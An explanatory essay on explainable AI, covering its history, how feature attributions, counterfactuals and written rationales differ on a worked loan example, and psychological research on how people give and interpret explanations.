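# How explanations of AI decisions change what people understand, predict and judge

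## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what can it change?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. In this field, a "decision" is any output, such as a diagnosis, a label on a photograph, a credit score or a paragraph of advice. An explanation gives a particular person an answer to a question about why a system decided as it did. Computer scientists have devised many ways to produce such answers, but only experiments on people can show how these answers affect the people who receive them.

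### Why reading the code does not help

In an ordinary program, a programmer has written out the steps, so someone else can read them and find the one that produced a result. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. The finished system runs each new input through those numbers. Its code shows the arithmetic, but no line corresponds to the reason one applicant gets a loan and another does not.

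Publishing a model's weights would do very little to explain its decisions. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, notes that the weights of a multi-layer neural network are unlikely to inform anyone, including developers. Large current models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread what they represent across them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates this kind of opacity from two more familiar kinds, in which a company or state keeps its algorithm secret or the reader lacks the technical training to follow it. A court could address the secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a reader could learn to program, but even an expert with all the parameters would still be unable to trace how the model reached its decision.

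### From MYCIN to XAI

People have wanted AI systems to explain their decisions since at least the 1970s, when researchers built expert systems. These programs applied if-then rules drawn from human specialists. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on infections. Preece recounts that physicians could type HOW after a conclusion to see the rules behind it, or WHY when prompted for a piece of data to see what goal the answer would serve.

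These traces were accurate but often unsatisfying. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites a MYCIN rule that treated an infected patient's home in the San Joaquin Valley as a sign that the cause might be a fungus. A trace could show that the program had applied this rule, but not what living there has to do with fungus, because nobody had put that into the program. Physicians cared about such explanations. In a ranking of fifteen desirable abilities for diagnostic systems, which Mueller and colleagues also report, explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. By 1988, the computer scientists Moore and Swartout were using the phrase "recap as explanation" myth for the idea that replaying a program's steps amounts to explaining them. Researchers turned to systems that kept track of what the user already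 knew and could answer follow-up questions, but work on explanation declined during the 1990s.

The abbreviation XAI first appeared in 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but caught on only after DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, used it to name a funding programme. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, say the field consolidated when that programme began in 2016. That same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many people read as granting a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, found no legally binding right in the text. They argued that even a binding one would cover only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal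 or similarly serious effects.

DARPA wanted explanations that served users as well as developers, and its programme included a series of user studies. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the programme describe finding reasonable quantitative measures as one of the hard parts. Much of the wider field skipped such studies, which was roughly Tim Miller's complaint in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that circulated as a preprint from 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. Miller reviewed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He argued that most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation looks like, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. His account of everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and conversational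 gave the field claims it could test.

### Explanation, justification, interpretability

Researchers have never agreed on the vocabulary. Miller uses a definition from the researchers Biran and Cotton, in which interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats "explainability" as the same thing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two words, using interpretability for how a model works in general and explainability for why it produced a specific output. Miller's definition has an advantage for studying the audience because it includes an observer, and the same system can be interpretable to its developer but opaque to its customers.

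An explanation is one way to make a decision more interpretable. Another is to build a system simple enough to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

A justification, unlike an explanation, is an argument that a decision is good, whether or not it describes how the system reached the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan. "Your two missed payments took six points off your score" is an explanation. "People who miss payments default more often" is a justification, and it could be true even if the bank's software never looked at missed payments. Writers on the subject often mix up the two. The 2026 paper on human-centred language models describes explainability as giving users a "comprehensible justification" for outputs, and the glossary of Afroogh and colleagues uses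 the same word for what language models offer when they account for their own answers. The difference matters because a justification can persuade someone without telling them anything about the system.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula that adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment and adds 1 for each year in the current job. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant has an income of $50,000, two missed payments and three years in her job. Her score is 10 − 6 + 3 = 7, so the lender refuses her. Real credit models are much more complicated, but this formula is simple enough for anyone to check whether an explanation of the decision is accurate.

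A **feature attribution** gives each input a number (or a colour, on an image) showing how much it contributed to the output compared with a reference case, usually an average one. For example, the average applicant might earn $60,000, have missed one payment and have held their job for four years.

| Input | Refused applicant | Points | Average applicant | Points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
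| Income | $50,000 | +10 | $60,000 | +12 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −6 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in the job | 3 | +3 | 4 | +4 | −1 |
| Total | | 7 | | 13 | −6 |

The three attributions add up to the whole gap between 13 and 7. Most examples of this kind use LIME or SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, divides the gap between the average output and the actual output among the inputs, averaging each input's share over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. For a weighted sum like the lender's, if the inputs vary independently, SHAP gives each input its weight times its distance from the average, so income gets 2 × (5 −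 6) = −2.

The attributions depend on the comparison. If the applicant is compared with someone who has the same income and time in the job but a clean payment record, that person also scores 13. The attributions are now 0, −6 and 0, so the missed payments account for the whole difference in score. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they use different comparisons, and a person who sees only the numbers may not know which comparison was used.

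A **counterfactual explanation** states a change to the input that would have changed the output. With one fewer missed payment, the applicant would have scored exactly 10 and got the loan. Either an income of $65,000 or six years in the job would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes as little as possible, but they leave open how to measure distance, which determines whether one payment is a smaller change than $15,000. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than a single "closest" one, partly because people can change some things and not others. For example, the applicant can stay in her job, but she can't go back and make a payment she missed.

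**Example-based explanations** show people similar cases and leave them to draw their own conclusions. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe methods that use the trained model itself to find the past cases most like the present one. The lender might show two past applicants who had each been in their job for three years. One had an income of $50,000 and one missed payment, scored 10 and got a loan. The other had an income of $60,000 and two missed payments, scored 9 and did not get one. A careful reader could work out that one missed payment outweighs $10,000 of income, but someone who missed this might conclude that the lender is biased against higher earners.

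A **written rationale** gives reasons in prose, such as "We refused your application because of two missed payments, which your income and your time in the job did not outweigh." This fits the formula. "We refused your application because your income is low for the amount you asked to borrow" sounds just as plausible, but it is false because the formula doesn't include the loan amount. A reader couldn't tell this from the wording alone. When a language model writes a rationale for its own answer, researchers call it a self-explanation.

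All the numbers above are exact because the lender's formula is a plain sum. Attributions for a neural network are usually approximations, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an approximation can mislead a lay reader who does not know where it stops being accurate. If the lender also rejected anyone with three missed payments, whatever their score, an attribution comparing the applicant's two missed payments with the average of one would not reveal that rule. Afroogh and colleagues argue that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely would be an interpretable model and nobody would need the black box. They would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than explain them afterwards. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted in 2016 that a simpler explanation would not match the model everywhere, and asked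 only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. Whether that is close enough surely depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

### Three things an explanation can change

*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes the aims of DARPA's programme, which were to give users an explanation of individual decisions, an understanding of the system's strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it would behave in future. Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned with another outcome, whether a user trusts a prediction enough to act on it. An explanation may therefore have at least three separate effects. It may help a person understand the system better, help them predict it better, or change how they evaluate its decisions, which includes deciding whether to follow them.

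There is reason to expect understanding, prediction and judgement to improve together, because people predict what a system will do from a mental model, their internal picture of how it works. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations in order to build a stable model for prediction and control. On this view, a better mental model should lead to better predictions, and better predictions should lead to sounder judgements about when to go along with the system. This is a reasonable hope, but each step can fail, as the case of the refused applicant shows.

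Suppose she thought the lender compared her with past borrowers, and now learns that it adds points for income and time in the job and subtracts points for missed payments. She understands the decision better, but she still doesn't know the weights or the pass mark, so she can't predict the outcome for a neighbour with $70,000, three missed payments and four years in the job (14 − 9 + 4 = 9, a refusal). She also has no new reason to think her own refusal fair or unfair.

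Now suppose a friend tells her instead that the lender rejects anyone with two missed payments. This is true for applicants with her income and time in the job, because one missed payment leaves them with a score of 10 and two leave them with 7. She can predict those cases perfectly while wrongly believing that the lender considers only missed payments. But she would wrongly predict a rejection for an applicant with an income of $90,000, two missed payments and three years in the job, who scores 15 and gets the loan. The tip also doesn't change her opinion of the lender.

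Her opinion can also change without her learning anything more about the formula. Suppose the lender writes that experienced credit officers designed the scoring system and that it treats every applicant alike, and she drops her complaint. Mueller and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a system's makers say that the best physicians in the country supplied its input. Conversely, an applicant could learn the whole formula, predict every case correctly, and still think that three points for a missed payment is too harsh.

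The loan officer who sees the refusal on a screen has a practical reason to evaluate it, because the officer must accept or override it. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which is psychological confidence in the system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on it. An officer may distrust the score but follow it anyway because the manager insists.

An explanation can make someone's evaluation of a system better or worse, whether it raises or lowers their trust. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of its test cases right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. This explanation gave people good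 reason to trust the classifier less. The lender's letter about its credit officers encourages more trust without giving any reason for it. Miller notes that the person giving an explanation may have different goals from the person receiving it, and that an explainer who wants trust may gain more of it from a convincing story than from the true cause.

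## How do people explain things to one another?

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made the central complaint of Miller's survey in a short workshop paper, *Explainable AI*, the same year the survey first circulated. They compared XAI researchers to "inmates running the asylum", a phrase that the software designer Alan Cooper had used for programmers who design products for themselves instead of their customers. To test this, they went through a reading list that XAI researchers had compiled for a workshop. Seventeen of the papers were about explainable AI. Only one based its method on research into how people explain things, and only four tested their explanations with data on human behaviour. Three others were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. The sample is small, as they admit, and the count makes some good work look worse than it is. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues,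 who devised LIME, cited none of the relevant research but had run several experiments on people.

Miller draws four findings from philosophy and psychology. People explain why one thing happened rather than another, they select their explanations from a much larger set of causes, they find causes more persuasive than probabilities, and they explain things as a social act. The evidence is much stronger for some of these findings than for others, and it is weakest for the one about probabilities.

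### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. The outcome that happened is called the fact, and the one they expected or have in mind instead is called the foil. When the refused loan applicant asks for an explanation, the refusal is the fact and approval is the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between them. A foil is always an outcome, so it differs from the changed input in a counterfactual explanation, which in her case is one fewer missed payment.

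The same event can need different explanations depending on the foil, the alternative it is compared with. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why there is one in India rather than in another country that had the same drought. That difference may exist because India's government had not built up food reserves. Both the drought and the lack of reserves are causes of the famine, but each explains only one of the two differences.

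Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference as long as Jones did not have untreated syphilis too. If both men had it, it would still be a cause of Smith's paresis, but it would not explain why only Smith developed paresis.

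The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker rule, under which an explanation need only give a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. His own example was why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Lipton tests the rule by supposing that both universities had invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would satisfy the rule, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it clearly wouldn't explain his choice. The Difference Condition rules it out because Oxford's invitation is its counterpart.

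Miller shows the practical benefit of contrast with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods by a few simple features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose a user asks why the program labelled a picture as a beetle. A full answer would go through all five features. If the user asks why it is a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. Both beetles and flies have six legs, so if the user asks why it isn't a fly, the answer is that the animal has two eyes and a fly has five. A contrastive answer is shorter, and it is easier to give because the explainer needs to know only the causes that differ. The alternative the user names also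 gives the explainer a clue to what the user has misunderstood.

Contrast doesn't always narrow an explanation down to one answer. In this table, a beetle and a fly differ in a single feature, but a beetle and a spider differ in four, and the Difference Condition doesn't determine which of them to mention. Lipton admits that real cases seldom have only one difference, and that a fuller theory would have to cover differences that work against each other. For example, suppose the applicant refused under the loan formula, who earns $50,000, asks why her colleague got a loan on only $40,000. He has no missed payments and, like her, has been in his job for three years, so he scores 8 − 0 + 3 = 11, while she scored 7. Her two missed payments explain the contrast. Her higher income counted in her favour, and the Difference Condition doesn't determine whether a good answer should mention it.

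Some experimental evidence supports the idea that explaining makes people look for contrasts. Miller reports a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features overall, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished one category from another.

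In everyday speech, people often leave the foil out. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would also be a reason to do that. People are good at working out the foil from language and tone, but a machine may have to ask or guess. It can't take the question to mean "rather than not opening the door", because, as Lipton showed, a proper answer would then have to give all the causes. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil. For example, a system that diagnoses glaucoma could compare a patient with typical people who don't have it.

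Some why-questions may have no foil at all. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber recognise three kinds of contrast. The loan applicant could ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her colleague, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. They also recognise plain questions, which people typically ask out of curiosity about how some fact fits into the world, and which they think are answered by an unbroken chain of causes leading up to the fact. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention another sceptic, the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories could cope even if they were. Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations also goes further than Lipton, one of his main sources, who wrote only that "many why-questions are contrastive". Lipton's weaker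 claim is probably enough for AI decisions, since someone who questions a decision has usually expected a different one.

### Choosing one cause out of thirty

Even a simple event has many causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story about a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long. According to Miller, the diagram had over 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such an event mention one or two causes, and they tend to agree on which ones, so the choice is not arbitrary.

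People choose which cause to cite partly by how abnormal it is. The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem to explain it much better. Hilton and Ben Slugoski account for this with their abnormal conditions model. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles do not have faulty seals, so people pick the seals. This fits well with the idea of contrast, because the natural foil for a disaster is an ordinary launch, where oxygen is also present.

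The car accident in Hilton's diagram came from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their story, a truck hits and kills Mr Jones on his way home. He has gone through a yellow light, and the teenager driving the truck is on drugs. Some participants read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view, and others read that he had taken his usual route but left early. They imagined themselves as his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". The first group were more likely to wish away the unusual route, and the second group the early departure. Neither group simply picked the least probable event in the story. The causes of the accident were the same when people imagined themselves as the teenager's family instead, but they more often wished away something the teenager had done.

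People also favour deliberate acts as explanations. In an experiment by Hilton and colleagues, ice on a road caused an accident. The ice was there because someone had sprayed the road on purpose, someone had put water on it unintentionally, or there had been a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act the best explanation, followed by the unintentional act and then the storm. In a story used in another study, Mr Bianchi gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late for four reasons, including heavy traffic and a drink at a bar. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the drink at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

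Most classifiers have no intentions that an explanation could cite, but some of their inputs record people's deliberate actions. Miller suggests that explanations may be more intuitive if they give these inputs priority.

### Do probabilities matter?

Miller concludes that "Probabilities probably don't matter" when people explain things, although he adds that truth and likelihood do. He means partly that a statistic alone is a poor explanation. A student who asks her teacher why she got 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%, because she wants to know why she lost marks. The example is convincing, but it isn't experimental evidence.

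A statistic can explain a machine learning system's decision when it helped cause that decision. Miller cites Josephson and Josephson, who imagine a bag that contains only red balls. The contents don't explain why any one ball is red (perhaps someone painted it), but they do explain why a person who reached into the bag took out a red ball. A trained classifier's decision is more like taking out the ball. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism because the word often came with that label in its training messages, so that pattern was a cause of the decision.

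Miller also found that people don't always prefer the most probable explanation. In a study by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants considered a woman called Cheryl who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated pregnancy, which would explain all three symptoms, as a better explanation than a combination of mononucleosis, having stopped exercising and a stomach virus. They seem to have preferred it because it was simpler.

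Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that Read and Marcus-Newhall's participants could have preferred the simpler explanation purely because it was more probable. If each of the four conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of the last three together would be only one in a thousand. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how likely each condition was, and multiplying these estimates together made the complicated explanation less probable in every story.

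Lombrozo used invented diseases to separate the effects of simplicity and probability on which explanation people choose. Participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. Participants weren't told how common the diseases were, and 96% chose the one that caused both. Of these, 39% said they chose it because it was more likely, another 39% because it alone could account for both symptoms, and only 17% because it was simpler. A different group chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one found in 73 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other in 50. In this group, 92% chose the more common disease.

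In later experiments, Lombrozo told participants how common each disease was (the base rates) and made the pair of diseases more probable than the single one. People needed disproportionately strong evidence before they would switch to the pair. Those who chose an unlikely single disease could also overestimate how common it was. But people could overcome their preference for the simple explanation when the pair was unmistakably more probable.

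People seem to care about probability and to use simplicity to judge it when they have no clear numbers, so these experiments don't show that probability is irrelevant to them. The experiments also compare one cause with two, which provides little evidence about whether people prefer causes to statistics. People don't always prefer the simpler explanation, either. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, by Johnson, Valenti and Keil, describes preferences for both simple and complex explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects. It was only modest when the two causes worked together to produce a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement.

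### What the listener already knows

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened and then tells someone. The second stage follows the rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four groups of maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Miller thinks the maxims apply to pictures and charts as much as to speech.

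People leave out of their explanations what they think the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was really a researcher. Some believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants chose abnormal factors that they thought their partner had not heard about.

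Listeners rely on these rules too, so an explainer who breaks them can mislead people without saying anything false. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received irrelevant details about him. Compared with people who knew only his hours, they predicted higher grades when he studied 3 hours and lower grades when he studied 31. They apparently assumed that the details mattered because someone had chosen to include them. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random. Displays that list every input to a model, however small its contribution, may mislead people in the same way.

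However, a good explanation can mention something the listener already knows. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl ruled this out in a formal definition of explanation, but *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, gives a counterexample. Bob knows that a house had a thatched roof and that it hadn't rained recently, but he doesn't know what makes houses catch fire. If he asks why this one did, "it had a thatched roof" can be the best answer, because it tells him that the thatch mattered.

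Harding and colleagues measure the quality of an explanation by how much it helps the listener act:

Goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) × R(a) − Σ π(a) × R(a)

Here m is the explanation, a is an action the listener might take, and R(a) is how well that action would turn out. π(a) is the probability that the listener takes the action without the explanation, and π(a | m) is the probability after hearing it. Each sum runs over all the possible actions. Suppose Bob owns another thatched house and can afford either a new roof or sprinklers. Only the roof would prevent a fire, so R is 1 for the roof and 0 for the sprinklers. If he would otherwise choose at random, his expected value is 0.5. After hearing that the first house burned because of its thatch, he replaces the roof and gets 1, so the explanation's goodness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Because there was oxygen in the air" would leave him choosing at random,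 so its goodness is 0.

In this model, a helpful speaker also considers how much effort an explanation takes, which favours short ones. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a longer version of the theory, argues that several familiar features of explanations emerge from conversation, as long as "why" and "because" convey that one thing depends on another. On this view, brevity and novelty are often useful but need not be part of the definition of an explanation. However, the model assumes that the speaker wants the listener to do well, which may not be true of a lender who would rather not receive a complaint.

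### Reasons and causes

People explain each other's behaviour differently from how they explain the weather. The psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of these explanations, which Miller considers the most complete of its kind, first distinguishes intentional from unintentional behaviour. Suppose a human loan officer turns down an applicant. People would normally explain this by giving his reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires behind the decision. For example, he thought she would miss payments and wanted to avoid a loss. They might instead mention something that led to those reasons, such as his cautious personality. Or they might take his intention for granted and cite an enabling factor that made the action possible, such as the bank letting him refuse loans on his own authority. If he had turned her down by accident because he mistyped her income, people would give only a cause. Everyday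 language reflects this difference, since people ask about someone's reasons for choosing a book but not for falling over.

Malle argues that explaining someone's action by background factors can make them look less rational and less in control than explaining it by their reasons. The wording of a reason can also indicate whether the speaker shares the person's belief. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees with her about the key, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves room for doubt.

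People readily apply this way of talking to things that have no intentions. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. De Graaf and Malle conclude that people will expect AI systems to explain themselves as people do. Miller thinks such explanations could work well for systems that actually plan towards goals. For example, if a planning program always picks the cheapest route, this preference is a background factor, similar to a personality trait.

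Reasons may not be a good way to explain the decisions of many other systems. "The system thought you were a risk" sounds like a reason, but the lender's formula only added and subtracted points. Miller himself says that folk psychology, the everyday talk of beliefs and desires, "describes how we think we think", and that these states may not cause what people do. An explanation that uses beliefs and desires can therefore feel natural without describing how the decision was made.

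### When people ask for explanations

People tend to ask for explanations of things that seem abnormal or unexpected to them. Malle gives two broader motives. People use explanations to find meaning when things they know seem to contradict each other, and to manage social life, for example by changing what others believe or feel. Miller warns that a system that explains every decision, whether or not anyone asks, may become more distracting over time, because people need fewer explanations as they learn how it behaves.

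In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) add that people sometimes avoid explanations. They apply Sharot and Sunstein's general theory of information-seeking, in which people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. People often misjudge all three. For example, someone using an AI system for financial planning might skip a section on its limitations because reading it would be worrying. Someone else might keep asking why a forecast is bad, believing that understanding it will help, when they can't change the outcome. Beretta and Rinzivillo haven't tested these predictions on users, but they raise a problem for any system that waits for people to ask. People may not ask about the mistakes they most need to find, because a wrong answer that looks normal doesn't surprise them.

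### Should machines explain things as people do?

Miller argues that if people explain things to one another in this way, AI researchers should start from the same principles. The best argument for this is that people will bring their usual expectations to an AI system's explanation, as the experiment with David's grades suggests, so a designer who ignores those expectations may mislead people by accident. But this doesn't mean that a machine should choose causes as a person would, and researchers should test directly on AI systems whether explanations designed on these principles work better.

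Short explanations between people rely on shared knowledge. An engineer explaining the Challenger disaster can leave out the oxygen because everyone knows about oxygen. Explaining an AI system this way is harder because people know much less about what it relies on. Someone using the newsgroup classifier would be unlikely to guess that it relied on message headers, and an explanation that treated the headers as background would leave out the most important fact about the classifier.

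When people choose which causes to mention, they mix up causing something with being to blame for it. Samland and Waldmann told participants about a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the stationery cupboard. A professor and an assistant each took one, and then there were none left. Participants rated the professor, who wasn't allowed to take pens, as more than three times as strong a cause as the assistant, although both had done the same thing. A lender that copied this habit would tend to mention the applicant's missed payments before its own pass mark, although both led to the refusal. Customers might well find that explanation natural, and it would also suit the lender.

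Miller also suggests that it may sometimes be better to give people a less likely but more convincing explanation, if the aim is to get them to act in a positive way. That would use a fact about human psychology to justify misleading people, and it depends on the explainer being right about what is good for them. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an explainer picks an explanation that discourages people from contesting a decision. For example, a company might cite someone's postcode when the postcode is a proxy for a legally protected characteristic.

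Contrastive explanations are safer in one respect, because the Difference Condition requires a real cause. But whoever chooses the foil still has a lot of influence over what the explanation suggests. If the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who differs only in having a clean payment record, her missed payments explain the refusal. If it compares her with someone who differs only in earning $65,000, her income explains it. Both explanations are true, but the first suggests that she was careless and the second that the lender favours people with more money.

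## By what mechanisms does an explanation change what a person believes?

An explanation of one decision can help someone predict other decisions only if they generalize from it. Heider's idea that people look for explanations to predict and control events depends on such generalization. Psychologists have studied how people generalize from explanations, mostly using plants, animals and objects as examples. Other researchers have since built and tested accounts of how people interpret explanations of AI systems.

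### Carrying an explanation over to new cases

Suppose a flower is purple because of a mineral in the soil, and its colour attracts bees. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and processes that produce the colour, such as the mineral, while a functional explanation describes what the colour is for, which is attracting bees. Both explanations are true, but the mechanistic one gives reason to expect that other plants in the same soil will be purple, while the functional one gives reason to expect that other flowers that rely on bees will be.

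In *Explanation and inference* (2014), Lombrozo and Gwynne tested whether the kind of explanation people use affects how they generalize. They told participants both the cause and the function of a feature of an invented organism or object, then asked for, supplied or primed one kind of explanation. People who explained the feature by its function were more likely to expect it in other things with the same function. Mechanistic explanations were also linked to expecting the feature in things with the same parts and processes, but less strongly. The psychologist Bob Rehder found that when people had a causal explanation for a property, they relied on that explanation more than on overall resemblance to decide what else had the property.

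If a lender explains a loan refusal by giving its purpose, which is to avoid losses, the applicant might expect the lender to consider her debts as well, even though its formula ignores them.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that explaining also encourages people to look for broad patterns, which helps them learn patterns that always hold but hinders them when a pattern has exceptions. Their participants were producing explanations, not reading them, but the refused applicant could make the same mistake if she attributed her refusal to her two missed payments and overlooked high earners who get the loan despite missing two payments.

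### Comparing the machine's reasons with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a machine's explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. Their theory covers saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Before seeing a map, people assume that the AI will label a picture as they would. When they see the map, they shift their belief towards whichever label would have led them to highlight the same regions. Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

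P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the picture, e is the saliency map and c is a label the AI might have chosen. P(c | x) is how likely the person thought that label was before seeing the map, and P(c | e, x) is how likely they think it is afterwards. The sum runs over all the labels they are considering. The remaining term, p(e | c, x), represents how likely the person would have been to give this map as an explanation for that label:

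p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity is 1 if the AI's map has the same pattern as the person's own map for the label, and 0 if the two maps share no highlighted region. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as similarity decreases.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and someone is 80% sure that the AI labelled it "dog" and not "ball". They would highlight only the dog to explain the first label and only the ball to explain the second. The AI's map gives the dog a brightness of 0.6 and the ball a brightness of 0.8, so its similarity to the person's "dog" map is 0.6 and its similarity to their "ball" map is 0.8. If λ is 5, the likelihoods are 5 × exp(−2) ≈ 0.68 for "dog" and 5 × exp(−1) ≈ 1.84 for "ball". The person's new confidence in "dog" is

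(0.68 × 0.8) / (0.68 × 0.8 + 1.84 × 0.2) ≈ 0.60

The map has reduced their confidence from 80% to 60%. If it had highlighted only the ball, their confidence would have dropped to about 3%.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had given each of 89 pictures. Only some of them saw a saliency map. Other participants marked the regions they thought were important for each label. The researchers used the guesses made without maps as the starting beliefs and the marked regions as people's own explanations. Across the pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how well people who saw the maps guessed. A version that used only the starting beliefs did significantly worse.

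People who saw no map guessed 73% of the time that the AI had chosen the correct label, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89 pictures. The maps made guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The average gain of 8 points therefore depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If the effects were the same for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the maps would make guesses slightly less accurate on average. The theory also explains why the maps reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The AI can reach the right label using a strange part of the picture, which people will then take as a sign that it chose a different label.

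### Why readers need knowledge of their own

Someone who relies on an AI usually wants to know whether its output is right, not just what the output is. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that an explanation cannot help with this on its own, however well the person understands it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Explanations such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals come entirely from the model, so they contain no information about the right answer beyond what the model has.
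2. The model has already used that information to make the best prediction it can.
3. A person who has not seen the prediction can use the explanation to guess it, because both come from the same model.
4. Once the person has seen the prediction, the explanation adds nothing about whether it is right. If they know nothing about the task, they can do no better than follow it.
5. An explanation can therefore help people catch errors only if they combine it with their own intuitions about the task.

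Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with sports, but not whether that connection is correct.

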